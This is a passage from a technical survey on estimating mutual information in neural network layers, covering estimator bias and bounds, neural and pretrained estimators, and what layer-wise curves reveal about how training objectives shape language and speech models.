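At 5 million samples, the formula works well if one knows how many combinations are possible. In practice this number is unknown, so people usually substitute the number of combinations that occurred, as in the version of Miller-Madow that Paninski describes. This removes only 0.39 of the 1.01 nats. At 500,000 samples both versions fail, one leaving 2.5 nats of spurious information and the other giving an impossible −7 nats. The second row matters because filtering by output token shrinks the sample. In the masked model, the researchers also kept only tokens that had been swapped for random ones, which training does to 1.5% of tokens.

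*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives an error guarantee for the corrected estimate when there are at least 15 samples per possible outcome, which here would mean 150 million states. If the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes, the worst-case error does not approach zero, with or without the correction. Paninski warns that estimates in this regime are probably biased even when described as bias-corrected, and that the usual error bars greatly understate the problem.

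In *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, Paninski proves that some estimator converges on the true entropy even when there are fewer samples than bins. The best estimators known do about as well with n samples as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n, so they would do about as well with 5 million states as the plug-in estimate does with 77 million. A simpler safeguard is to shuffle the token labels, recompute the estimate, and report it beside the real one, much as Gröger and colleagues did for similarity scores. The shuffled value overstates the bias for a layer that separates tokens well, but it shows how large the bias could be.

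Voita and colleagues cite Paninski's 2003 paper on the difficulty of estimating information from finite samples in many dimensions, and they give this difficulty as their reason for moving on to CCA.

### From canonical correlations to information

If two layers are jointly Gaussian, there is no need for clusters. The earlier conversion for a single correlation applies to each canonical correlation ρᵢ, and the results add up:

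I(X;Y) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²) nats

Each pair of canonical variables contributes its own term, because different pairs are uncorrelated and, for Gaussian variables, that makes them independent.

The conversion is far from linear. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83 nats and one of 0.99 contributes 1.96. Across 512 directions with the same correlation, the totals are 425 and 1,003 nats, so the information more than doubles while the mean CCA score rises by only 10%. At a correlation of exactly 1 the term is infinite, since a real number copied without error carries unlimited detail. One perfectly preserved direction therefore makes the total infinite, whatever the correlations of the other 511. In the two-coordinate example with canonical correlations of 1 and 0, mean CCA was 0.5, but the mutual information is infinite if the coordinates are Gaussian.

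For this reason, CCA scores and information scores can disagree about the same pair of layers even in the one case where an exact formula connects them. The formula also doesn't apply to the information between a layer and a word, because a word is a label and has no Gaussian distribution. That information cannot exceed the entropy of the vocabulary.

### What a sample can guarantee

Some of these problems belong to the data and no estimator can remove them. Suppose a procedure turns N pairs of observations into a number and, whatever distribution the pairs come from, this number is at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. McAllester and Stratos prove that for N of 50 or more, on any data at all, the number will be no higher than

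2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A related bound is tighter. If the procedure knows the joint distribution exactly and only has to sample the two variables separately, it still cannot guarantee more than ln N. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, extend the ln N limit to a procedure that has only samples of both, and conclude that a tight lower bound takes a sample exponential in the information.

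The proof rests on the birthday paradox. Draw 1,000 items from 100 million equally likely ones, and with a probability of 99.5% no item will appear twice. Draw 1,000 from a source with vastly more possibilities, such as all news articles, and again no item will appear twice. The two samples look alike, but the first source has an entropy of only 18.4 nats. A lower bound that is safe for both has to stay below 18.4, and since mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the same goes for a lower bound on information. (For 1,000 samples the theorem's limit is 18.8.)

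For 5 million samples, ln N is 15.4 nats and the more general limit is 36. The identity of one of 1,000 tokens carries at most 6.9 nats, so the theorem is not an obstacle to the 2019 measurements. Entire prompts can contain much more information. McAllester and Stratos estimate that two related news articles share about 120 bits, or 83 nats, and certifying that much under the more general limit would take around 10¹⁷ pairs. An estimate of how much a layer retains about a whole prompt can therefore be right, but nobody can guarantee it from samples alone without assuming something about the distribution.

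### Neural estimators

Since around 2018 many researchers have skipped the groups and trained a network to do the estimating. In the method called MINE, a network f gives a score to each pair of x and y. It sees true pairs, such as a state with its own token, and shuffled pairs, such as a state with the token of another. Training maximises

(average of f over true pairs) − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

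which for any f is at most the mutual information and for the best f equals it. The more easily a network can tell true pairs from shuffled ones, the more information the variables share.

The second average is the weak point because it is taken over exponentials, so a few very rare shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate it. An event with a probability of 1/N is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. If such an event had the maximum score F, it would add e^F/N to the average. A cautious researcher has to allow for this, which limits the estimate to at most F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N. The MINE paper included a proof that a moderate number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in it.

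A second popular method, contrastive predictive coding (CPC, also called InfoNCE), trains a network to pick the true partner of x out of k candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed ln k, because identifying one of k candidates provides at most that much information.

McAllester and Stratos instead propose writing the mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Y) and training one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y. The average log loss of each model is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and the sampling error in the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even when the entropy is large. However, the difference between the two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

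The methods were tested on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which the formula in the section before last gives the true mutual information. Each method was trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs (ln 128 is 4.85), with settings tuned to bring its estimate as close as possible to the true value.

| True information (nats) | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
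| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

CPC's estimates stop rising at its ceiling, and MINE underestimates by more as the information grows. MINE was unstable in ordinary runs, so its larger values here are its best case. The difference of entropies is accurate throughout, though it used Gaussian models, the correct family for this data. Logistic models, a slightly wrong family, did equally well. On real text, the difference of entropies gave the 120 bits mentioned above for related articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled ones, which is close to zero, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

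This approach suits the token problem well. The entropy of 1,000 token types is easy to estimate from 5 million occurrences, and a probe can be trained to predict the token from the hidden state. If the token entropy is known, subtracting the probe's loss on new examples from it gives a lower bound on the information the state contains about the token, up to sampling error, without clustering. A poor probe will make the bound loose.

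### Flow-based estimators

*FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025) compares true and shuffled pairs by turning one set into the other. With each pair plotted as a point, mutual information is the average logarithm of the factor by which the cloud of shuffled pairs has to shrink to become the cloud of true pairs. For two standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, the shuffled pairs form a round cloud and the true pairs form a narrow ellipse with 0.44 times the area. The negative logarithm of this ratio is 0.83 nats, which matches the Gaussian formula.

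FMMI works for clouds of any shape. It trains a network to give a velocity at every point and time, so that points starting in the shuffled cloud move into the true one. Training takes a shuffled pair and a true pair, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and fits the network's output there to the velocity along that line. The divergence of the velocity field measures how fast the cloud expands at a point, and the mutual information estimate is minus the average divergence. A variant moves only x and holds y fixed, which halves the number of dimensions if x and y are equally wide. This variant could also work for tokens, by moving the cloud of all hidden states into the cloud of states for one word.

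On synthetic distributions with known mutual information and 100,000 training samples, this variant was consistently more accurate than MINDE and InfoBridge, two leading estimators built on related generative models, and it used a twentieth as many training steps. Butakov and colleagues also prove an error bound, but it is too loose to be of almost any use for wide layers. Its main term shrinks as N^(−1/(d+5)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. Halving that term takes 128 times as much data in two dimensions and 2⁵¹⁷ times as much in 512. The method may perform far better than the bound guarantees, but experiments would have to justify using it on hidden states, and the published ones cover synthetic data and brain scans.

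### Pretrained estimators

All the neural methods so far need a new training run for each dataset. A study of 12 layers in three models would need 36 runs, and differences in how well each run went could be mistaken for differences between layers. In *ALICE*, Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi (2026) train one Transformer in advance on hundreds of thousands of synthetic distributions. Given samples from a new distribution as context, it estimates the mutual information without further training.

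ALICE adds noise to a pair (x, y) and predicts the direction back to the clean data. It does this once with noise on both x and y, once with noise on x only, and once with noise on y only. If x and y are independent, a clean y doesn't help restore x, so the predictions for x are the same whether or not y is noisy. Otherwise they differ, and the squared differences, weighted and averaged over all noise levels, equal the mutual information. This equality is exact if the predictions are perfect.

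Franzese and colleagues compared it with other estimators on 40 tasks with known answers. The table gives the average absolute error in nats for three sample sizes.

| Estimator | 1,000 samples | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| MINDE | 0.353 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| InfoNCE | 0.887 | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| MINE | 0.248 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| CCA with the Gaussian formula | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
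| KSG (distances to nearest neighbours) | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| InfoAtlas (an earlier pretrained estimator) | 0.253 | 0.271 | 0.276 |

The advantage is large with little data and slight with 10,000 samples. The old CCA formula comes second at 1,000 samples but barely improves with more, because most of its error comes from assuming the data are Gaussian. The comparison does not include FMMI.

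ALICE handles labels as well as continuous data. Franzese and colleagues used it to measure how much short stretches of DNA reveal about whether a sequence is a promoter, a region that switches a gene on. With 1,024 examples as context, the estimate was near zero along most of the sequence and peaked 30 to 32 bases before the start of the gene, within the range where biologists expect a known promoter motif. Relating a yes-or-no label to a string of bases is formally the same task as relating a word to a hidden state.

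However, the benchmark tasks and the training data have between 2 and 100 dimensions in total, while two Transformer layers of width 512 have 1,024. Errors were already growing towards 100 dimensions. For Gaussian data in which all the coordinates depend on one another, ALICE overestimated the information by 0.15 nats at 50 dimensions and 0.23 at 100. It also missed about 0.4 nats when the dependence had a spiral shape, even with only 6 or 10 dimensions. A researcher could first project the hidden states onto a few dozen directions chosen on separate data. By the data-processing inequality, the projected states cannot contain more information than the originals, and the choice of directions would influence the curve much as the choice of clusters does now.

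## The case that layer curves show how a training objective shapes processing

A curve could fall with depth because of the architecture, the training text or the prediction task, and the curve alone doesn't show which. Voita and colleagues (EMNLP 2019) therefore fixed the architecture and the text and varied the task. They hypothesised that the task determines how a token's representation changes from layer to layer, how tokens affect one another, and what kind of information a representation loses and gains.

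### One architecture, three tasks

Each of the three models has six layers and 512-dimensional hidden states, and all three started from the same weights. The MT model learned to translate English into German from 5.8 million sentence pairs. The LM and the MLM have no decoder and trained on the English half of those pairs.

The researchers repeated the work with other random initialisations, with English-French data, and with training sets of 2.5, 5.8 and 38 million pairs. They found the same patterns each time, so the curves are unlikely to be the result of chance in a single training run. All the published curves come from the English-German models trained on the full 5.8 million pairs.

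The control isn't perfect. The MLM trained for 1 million steps because earlier work had reported that masked training needs many steps, while the other two models trained until they converged. The LM also attends in only one direction, which complicates comparing it with the MLM. Comparing the MLM with the MT encoder is cleaner because each attends in both directions.

### Information about the input token and the output token

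The first experiment uses the cluster-based estimate of the mutual information between a hidden state and its input token, on text with nothing masked. The estimate falls from layer to layer in the LM. It falls much less sharply in the MT encoder, which makes sense because the decoder has to know which word to translate. In the MLM, it falls at first and then rises over the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the falling phase context encoding and the rising phase token reconstruction.

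Masked training rewards a model for rebuilding a word that is already in its input. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that nearly every word in ordinary text fits its context, so the model mostly reproduces its input.

The late rise is still ambiguous, because in ordinary text the input word and the correct output word are the same. The top layers could be recovering details of the input or forming a prediction that happens to match it. To separate the two, Voita and colleagues looked at MLM tokens that they had replaced with random ones, as in training. For example, the model might receive "The river table was muddy" instead of "The river bank was muddy". For such tokens, the estimated information about the input word ("table") falls with depth, while the information about the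 correct word ("bank") rises. The late rise in ordinary text therefore comes from the top layers forming a prediction.

In the LM, information about the current token also falls while information about the next token rises, but the two processes overlap more than in the MLM, where they look like separate stages. The MT encoder shows only the encoding phase because no single state in it has to predict an output word.

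These curves could explain an older probing result that Voita and colleagues cite. In 2018, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer tested how well the grammatical phrase around a word could be predicted from each layer of a recurrent language model. The predictions improved up to a certain layer and then got worse, while in a translation encoder they kept improving to the top layer. This is what one would expect if the upper layers of a language model lose information about the sentence so far to make room for information about the next word.

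### Distances between objectives and between layers

The next experiments use PWCCA distance, which is one minus a weighted average of the canonical correlations. They compare the state of every token in 5,000 sentences in one model with its state at the same layer of another. The baseline is the distance between models trained with the same objective but different initial weights. Distances between models with different objectives were much larger, so the score responds to the task, or to something that goes with the task, and not just to random differences between training runs.

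The MT encoder and the MLM were closer to each other than to the LM. Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unlike the LM, both models have access to the whole sentence, and both have to represent the current word, either to translate or reconstruct it. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons, but later work on pretraining does.

Voita and colleagues then measured the distance between adjacent layers of the same model. In the MT encoder, each layer changes the states less than the layer below it. In the LM and the MLM, the amount of change doesn't decline steadily. They see this as further evidence of phases, because a model that first encodes and then predicts has to discard whatever the prediction doesn't need, which causes large changes partway up the layers.

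The PWCCA curves are weaker evidence than the information curves. A PWCCA distance has no direction, so losing old content and gaining new content can produce the same value. An uneven curve is consistent with an encoding phase followed by a prediction phase, but also with many other accounts.

### Which tokens change and which tokens influence others

Averages over all tokens could hide differences between words, so Voita and colleagues split the tokens by frequency and computed the PWCCA distance between adjacent layers for each group. In the LM and the MT encoder, frequent tokens change more than rare ones at every layer, though in the LM the gap shrinks towards the top. The researchers speculate that the LM's top layers are predicting the next word, for which the current word's frequency matters less. In the MLM, rare tokens change more in the step from context encoding to reconstruction,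 apparently because a specific word is harder to recover from a generalised state when it is rare.

They also wanted to know how much a token affects the others around it. Their influence measure for a token at layer *l* works as follows:

1. Run the sentence as usual and save the states of all the other tokens after layer *l*.
2. Go back to the states just below layer *l* and run that layer again, but forbid the other tokens to attend to the chosen one.
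3. Repeat this over many sentences and compute the PWCCA distance between the two versions of the other tokens' states.

For example, suppose an attention head at "bank" gives a weight of 0.5 to "river", 0.3 to "bank" itself and 0.2 to "The". If the head is blocked from attending to "river", the other two weights grow to 0.6 and 0.4, because attention weights must sum to one. The new state at "bank" then lacks the content from "river" and has more from the other two words. If it is nearly the same as the original state, "river" has little influence on "bank" at this layer.

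Unlike the other measurements, this one changes the running model. The block applies to only one layer, so any information from "river" that reached "bank" at lower layers is still there. A token with little influence at layer 4 may therefore have already had its effect at layer 1. The comparison also stops at layer *l*, so it doesn't measure the effect on the output.

Rare tokens generally influenced others more than frequent ones did. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of the MT encoder and in every layer of the LM, but in the lower layers of the MLM they were not the most influential. In an earlier study of translation models, Voita and other colleagues found one attention head in the first encoder layer that tends to point to the rarest tokens in each sentence, whatever the language pair. This head would explain the spike in the first layer of the MT encoder.

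Voita and colleagues suspected that the MLM differs because its input is unreliable. Some of the words it receives are masks or random replacements, so it learns not to rely heavily on an unusual word before using the context. If so, unreliable input should have the same effect on the other two objectives. When they trained new LM and MT models with word dropout, replacing each input token with a random one 10% of the time, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

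This is the best-supported explanation in the study, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and got the result they had predicted. It also complicates their main thesis, since the difference in influence came from noise in the input, which is part of MLM training but has nothing to do with what the model predicts. "The objective" combines a prediction target, an attention pattern and a way of corrupting the input, and each can shape the layers separately.

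They also suggest that the attention head for rare tokens is probably a product of overfitting, but the evidence for this is weaker. The dropout test shows that the model relies on rare words when its input is clean. Showing overfitting would also require evidence that this reliance hurts performance on new text. Rare words usually carry more information than common ones, so attending to them may be sensible.

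Splitting the tokens by part of speech gave similar results. Prepositions, conjunctions and similar classes change more and influence other tokens less. These classes contain frequent words, so this adds little to the frequency result.

Kobayashi and colleagues later measured more directly how much context each token takes in, using 32 BERT and RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a variant of BERT). They split the output of each attention block, including the vector it adds to and the normalisation afterwards, exactly into a part from the token itself and a part from other tokens, then computed the length of each. In BERT-base, the part from other tokens made up 18.8% of the two lengths combined on average, whereas attention weights alone would suggest 97.1%. Most of the gap arises because the vector that attention adds to is much longer than anything attention adds.

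They also found that the share of context depends on word frequency, so the link between frequency and change is not specific to PWCCA. Their result for masks fits the two-stage account less easily. Mask positions take in a relatively large amount of context in the middle and later layers, where reconstruction should be under way. For a masked word, gathering context and predicting the word probably overlap.

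### What a token's nearest neighbours have in common

Voita and colleagues used their third method to examine which hidden states lie close together. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent in the vocabulary, collected 1,000 occurrences of each, and found the nearest neighbours of every occurrence at each layer. If neighbours usually share a property, such as the same preceding word, that property matters to how the layer arranges its states.

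The first property was the word's identity. To make the test difficult, the researchers mixed the 1,000 occurrences of each word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words whose embeddings are most similar. For "is", these include "are", "was" and "were". Neighbours picked at random would be the right word about 10% of the time. The curves look very similar to those for mutual information. The share of correct neighbours falls in the LM, falls much less in the MT encoder, and falls and then recovers in the MLM.

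Two-dimensional maps of the states show the same pattern. The researchers drew them with t-SNE, which tries to keep nearby points together. In the LM and the MT encoder, occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" mix more from layer to layer. In the MLM, with 15% of the tokens masked, the masked occurrences start in their own cluster and gradually separate by word in the higher layers.

Loss of positional information is measured by the average difference in sentence position between each occurrence and its five nearest neighbours. Information about position fades more in the LM and the MLM than in the MT encoder, where the states of "it" are still visibly ordered by position even at the top layer. This fits the task, because translation requires information about where each word stood, while a model that has formed its prediction of the next word no longer needs that information.

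The remaining properties concern context, including the identities of the words immediately to the left and right. In the LM, the previous word becomes less important with depth and the next word becomes more important. In the MLM, both neighbours become more important up to the second layer and then less important, as the two-stage account predicts.

The other is the supertag from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory of syntax in which each word has a label that specifies what it combines with and on which side. In "The cat eats fish", the supertag of "eats" is (S\NP)/NP. The forward slash means that "eats" needs a noun phrase (NP) on its right ("fish"), and the backslash means that it needs another on its left ("The cat") to form a sentence (S). Voita and colleagues got the supertags from an automatic tagger.

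Supertags are useful here because they can be split into a left part about the preceding words and a right part about the following words. When the LM processes "eats", it has already processed "The cat" but not "fish". In its lower layers, neighbouring representations increasingly share the left part of the supertag. In its higher layers, they share the left part less and the right part more. The LM therefore seems to encode the syntax of the sentence so far, then lose that information as it predicts what comes next. In the MLM, the importance of the whole supertag declines in the higher layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the same rise and decline in 2019 when they probed BERT for parts of speech, phrase structure and other linguistic properties.

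Voita and colleagues describe an MLM as "partially forgetting" a token's identity as its representation moves up through the layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the loss is indeed only partial. They trained a mapping from BERT's hidden states back to its input embeddings, then checked whether the closest embedding in the same sentence was the right one. They could identify the tokens to a large degree throughout the model, though not always in the later layers.

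Brunner and colleagues' test is easier than the one with ten similar words, because their sentences average 58 tokens and few of those tokens are close competitors. A state that has drifted towards "some form of the verb to be" still points to "is" if the sentence contains no "was". But they also report that identity information declines gradually with depth, which doesn't match the fall and recovery in the six-layer MLM. The models, texts and tests all differ, so this doesn't refute the six-layer result, but it is a reason not to assume that every masked model has a visible reconstruction stage.

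### How the three methods support one account

Voita (2020) gave an overall interpretation in the conference talk *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. In this view, language models gradually lose information about the past as they form predictions about the future. Masked language models first encode context and then reconstruct the token, while machine translation encoders refine each token with context but process it less.

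Because mutual information is so hard to estimate, Voita and colleagues used CCA and nearest neighbours partly to check their findings from the information curves.

Counting neighbours does not require estimating probabilities, so the finite-sample bias of the mutual information estimate cannot explain why the neighbour curves have the same shape. PWCCA uses neither clusters nor neighbours, and it also separates the steady MT encoder from the other two models. A flaw in any one method would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

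The methods are less independent than they look, because nearest neighbours and k-means both depend on distances between hidden states. Both curves can therefore fall when the states for "is" and "was" merely move closer together. PWCCA is less sensitive to distances, but it measures how much the states change, not whether they still identify the word. The agreement between the methods is good evidence that the objective affects how a layer arranges its states, but much weaker evidence that the layer has lost information.

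### Why masked pretraining beat left-to-right pretraining

In 2019 the standard approach to tasks such as classifying sentences was to pretrain a model on unlabeled text and then fine-tune it, meaning train it further on labeled examples. MLMs such as BERT were better starting points for this than LMs. Voita and colleagues hypothesized that this was because the top states of an LM represent neither side of the sentence well. In their account, information about the current token and its past disappears because it isn't needed for the prediction, and information about the future is missing because the model has no access to it. They did no fine-tuning experiments to test this hypothesis.

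The hypothesis involves two causes, the prediction target and one-way attention. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, varied the two separately. They moved the masked positions to the end of the text, so that even a model with one-way attention could use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. They trained 24 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of four models with 355 million parameters after fine-tuning on six language-understanding tasks.

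| Prediction target | One-way attention | Two-way attention |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 85.8 | 86.2 (two-way over the first part of the text only) |
| Masked token | 85.2 | 88.0 |

Changing only the target didn't help, and changing only the attention helped slightly. The clear gain came from changing both. At 6.7 billion parameters, the ordinary LM scored 88.6 and the MLM with two-way attention 91.0. The missing future therefore looks like a real handicap, as Voita and colleagues suspected. There is less support for their idea that the next-token target itself does damage, since a model with one-way attention gained nothing from swapping it for a masked target. (This comparison may be unfair to the masked target, which provides a training signal at only 15% of the tokens.)

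Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text. MLMs were generally better, especially at classifying sentences and answering questions. But in token classification, where a model labels individual words (for example as names of people or places), LMs consistently matched MLMs and, at 610 million parameters, beat them by a wide margin.

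This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 explanation. If LMs represent the current token badly, they should do worst at labeling individual tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so it may restore information that the top layer had lost. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with two-way attention, and Artetxe and colleagues had found that switching an LM to two-way attention lowers its score by 7.7 to 9.5 points, so the LMs did well on token classification despite a setup that probably put them at a disadvantage.

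Under a fixed training budget, spending the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masked prediction reliably beat using masked prediction throughout. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained finished models of both kinds for another 22,000 steps on masked prediction. The models first trained on next-token prediction did better on sentence and token classification and equally well on the other tasks.

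In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) dispute how far this goes. They trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their objective and attention pattern. The MLMs did better at classification and retrieval, and the LMs did better at generating text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an MLM with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while an LM with 400 million scored 88.2. Training the models on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gap in either direction.

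Weller and colleagues suspect that starting with next-token prediction helped in the other study because its budget was smaller, at 100 billion tokens. An LM learns from every token and an MLM only from the masked ones, so the LM has an early advantage that may not last. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also switched objectives differently. Weller and colleagues had their former LMs predict each masked token from the state at the previous position, which is not ordinary masked training. They also point out that the field has largely moved to left-to-right models because these generate text so well. MLMs still have the advantage in classification and retrieval that Voita and colleagues were explaining, but it no longer determines which kind of model most researchers build.

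Newer work supports the broader claim that training objectives shape layers. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted a 22-layer French masked language model to medical text. One version used masked training throughout. The other switched to next-token prediction for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked training for 1 billion. The detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6.

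Touchent and de la Clergerie used linear CKA to compare the layers of the two versions. In the lowest eight layers, the versions differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked runs with different random seeds. In the middle and upper layers, they differed about as much as the two masked runs did. Longer masked training afterwards didn't erase the difference. To test whether the low layers were responsible for the gain, they repeated the detour with those eight layers frozen, and the score dropped to 59.3. With the middle layers frozen instead, it was 61.2. The experiment confirmed that the low layers, which differed most by CKA, mattered for the gain.

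Their result also means that a model's current objective doesn't fully determine its layers, because earlier objectives leave traces. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) reports such traces in much larger models. It compares Qwen2.5, an ordinary LM, with two diffusion language models, which learn to restore a whole corrupted text. LLaDA was trained on this objective from the start, while Dream-7B began as a copy of Qwen2.5. In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between states at adjacent layers stayed above 0.95 through the first 13 layers. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream-7B had this plateau, and despite its diffusion training, Dream-7B had a curve that closely followed Qwen2.5's. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 differ in more than their objectives, so the plateau may have other causes. Dream-7B is more informative, because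 anyone inferring its latest objective from its layer curve would get it wrong.

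## Results in speech models, large language models and multimodal models

Many speech models learn by filling in masked stretches of a recording, much as an MLM fills in masked words. If reconstruction causes information about the input to return near the top of an MLM, the same should happen in these models. Speech researchers have tested this on a wide range of models and have checked whether the scores help with practical choices, such as which layer to use for a new task.

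### The return to the input in wav2vec 2.0

wav2vec 2.0 is an open speech model with two parts. A stack of convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring stretches of a signal, turns the raw waveform into a sequence of vectors called frames, each covering about 25 milliseconds. A Transformer then revises the frames. Training masks some of them, and the Transformer has to pick the true content of each masked stretch out of a set of distractors.

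Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, applied both 2019 scores, canonical correlation (CCA) and mutual information, to wav2vec 2.0. They studied a 12-layer version (Base) and two 24-layer versions (Large). Base and one Large version were trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and the other Large version on 60,000 hours. For CCA, they averaged the PWCCA scores in the two directions.

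Pasad and colleagues first compared each layer with the Transformer's input, using 150,000 frames. Similarity to the input falls over the lower layers and then rises again. They call this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that learn to reproduce their own input, and note that the 2019 masked language model shows the same pattern. After the model is fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the rise disappears and the upper layers move further from the input. Fine-tuning starts from the same architecture and pretraining, so the new task and its data must be responsible for the change.

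At least one of the top two layers usually departs from the trend of the layers below. This departure disappears when the input contains masks and the comparison includes only the masked segments. Information about phones (speech sounds) and words also rises in those two layers on masked segments, while it drops in the others. The top layers apparently perform the task they were trained for only when part of the input is masked, so curves from unmasked input need careful interpretation.

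The researchers then compared the layers with outside descriptions of the speech. These were mel filter bank features (80 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands), phone labels, word labels, and GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it in written text. For phones and words, they averaged the frames within each segment.

| Content | Score and sample | Highest in Base | Highest in the 60,000-hour model |
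|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (mel features) | CCA, 150,000 frames | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers |
| Phone (39 labels) | MI, 7,600 segments | Layers 6–7 | Layers 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity (500 labels) | MI, 6,900 segments | About the same as phones | Layers 12–18 |
| Word meaning (GloVe) | CCA, 4,800 segments | Layers 7–8 | Layers 14–16 |

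Pasad and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy from sound to phones to words to meaning. Sound is clearly separated from the rest, but in Base the other three peak within a layer or two of each other, so their order depends on small differences. The hierarchy is easier to see in the 60,000-hour model, where phone information dips around layers 13 to 17, where word information is highest. The large model trained on 960 hours doesn't show this dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the amount of training data rather than the size of the model.

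The sample used for the word estimates was also too small. Pasad and colleagues had enough data to fit the clusters, with 427,000 word segments for 5,000 clusters, but they estimated the information from only 6,900 other segments. If all words and clusters were equally common, the plug-in estimate would average about 5.4 nats out of a possible 6.2 even with the labels shuffled. For phones, with 500 clusters, it would average about 1.2 nats out of 3.7. The height of the word curve therefore means little. Its shape has better support, because they also tested, without using clusters, whether two segments with similar vectors were the same word, and the results followed the information curve in every version of the model.

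All of these scores describe the frames of one segment, just as the 2019 curves describe single tokens. Pasad and colleagues note that a drop in a score could mean the information has moved to other positions.

### Whether the loss or the target shapes the layers

Studying one model can't show which part of its training produces the pattern. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) compared 11 models in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. This time they fitted the CCA projections on one part of the data and scored them on another. They also included an untrained model with random weights. Its representations barely change from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the fall and return.

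The pattern was strongest in models that, like wav2vec 2.0, are trained to recover the frames entering the Transformer. It was weaker in HuBERT and its relatives, which are trained to predict a cluster label for each masked frame. The labels come from running k-means on an intermediate layer of an earlier model. In these models, phone and word content also peaked in higher layers and fell less towards the top.

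The two families differ in several ways at once, however. Both minimise a loss of the form

loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e_c)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, e_k)/τ) ]

where x is the model's output for a masked frame, e_c is the vector for the correct label, sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. In HuBERT the sum runs over all the labels. In wav2vec 2.0 it runs over the correct label and a sample of labels from other masked frames in the same recording, which makes the loss contrastive. HuBERT also trains in rounds, called iterations. The first predicts clusters of simple acoustic features. The second starts again from random weights and predicts clusters of the first model's hidden states. wav2vec 2.0 trains once and learns its labels along the way.

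In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the effect of the training loss from that of iterative refinement. They trained HuBERT with its usual loss and with a contrastive loss, for two iterations each, and measured PWCCA between each layer and the identities of phones, words and speakers.

The choice of loss had a much smaller effect than the iteration. In both first-iteration models, the correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting value, as in wav2vec 2.0. In both second-iteration models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. By contrast, information about the speaker was high at the end of the first-iteration models but dropped in the final layers of the second-iteration models.

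A second iteration also means more training, so Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two HuBERT iterations combined. It still resembled a first-iteration model. They did not isolate the effect of the number of clusters, which was 100 in the first iteration and 500 in the second. But a third iteration, again with 500, raised the correlation with words further and lowered the correlation with speakers, so the number of clusters is unlikely to explain all the differences between iterations.

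Whether this refutes the claim that the training objective sets the pattern depends on what "objective" means. Huo and Dunbar use the term for the form of the loss, and in that sense their result clearly counts against the claim, at least for masked speech models of this size. If the objective is what a model has to predict, it changes with each iteration because the labels change. The top layers return to surface acoustics in the first iteration, when the labels describe surface acoustics, and keep more abstract content in later iterations, when the labels reflect it. Voita and colleagues varied the prediction target (along with the attention pattern and the corruption of the input), so the speech result narrows their thesis more than it contradicts it.

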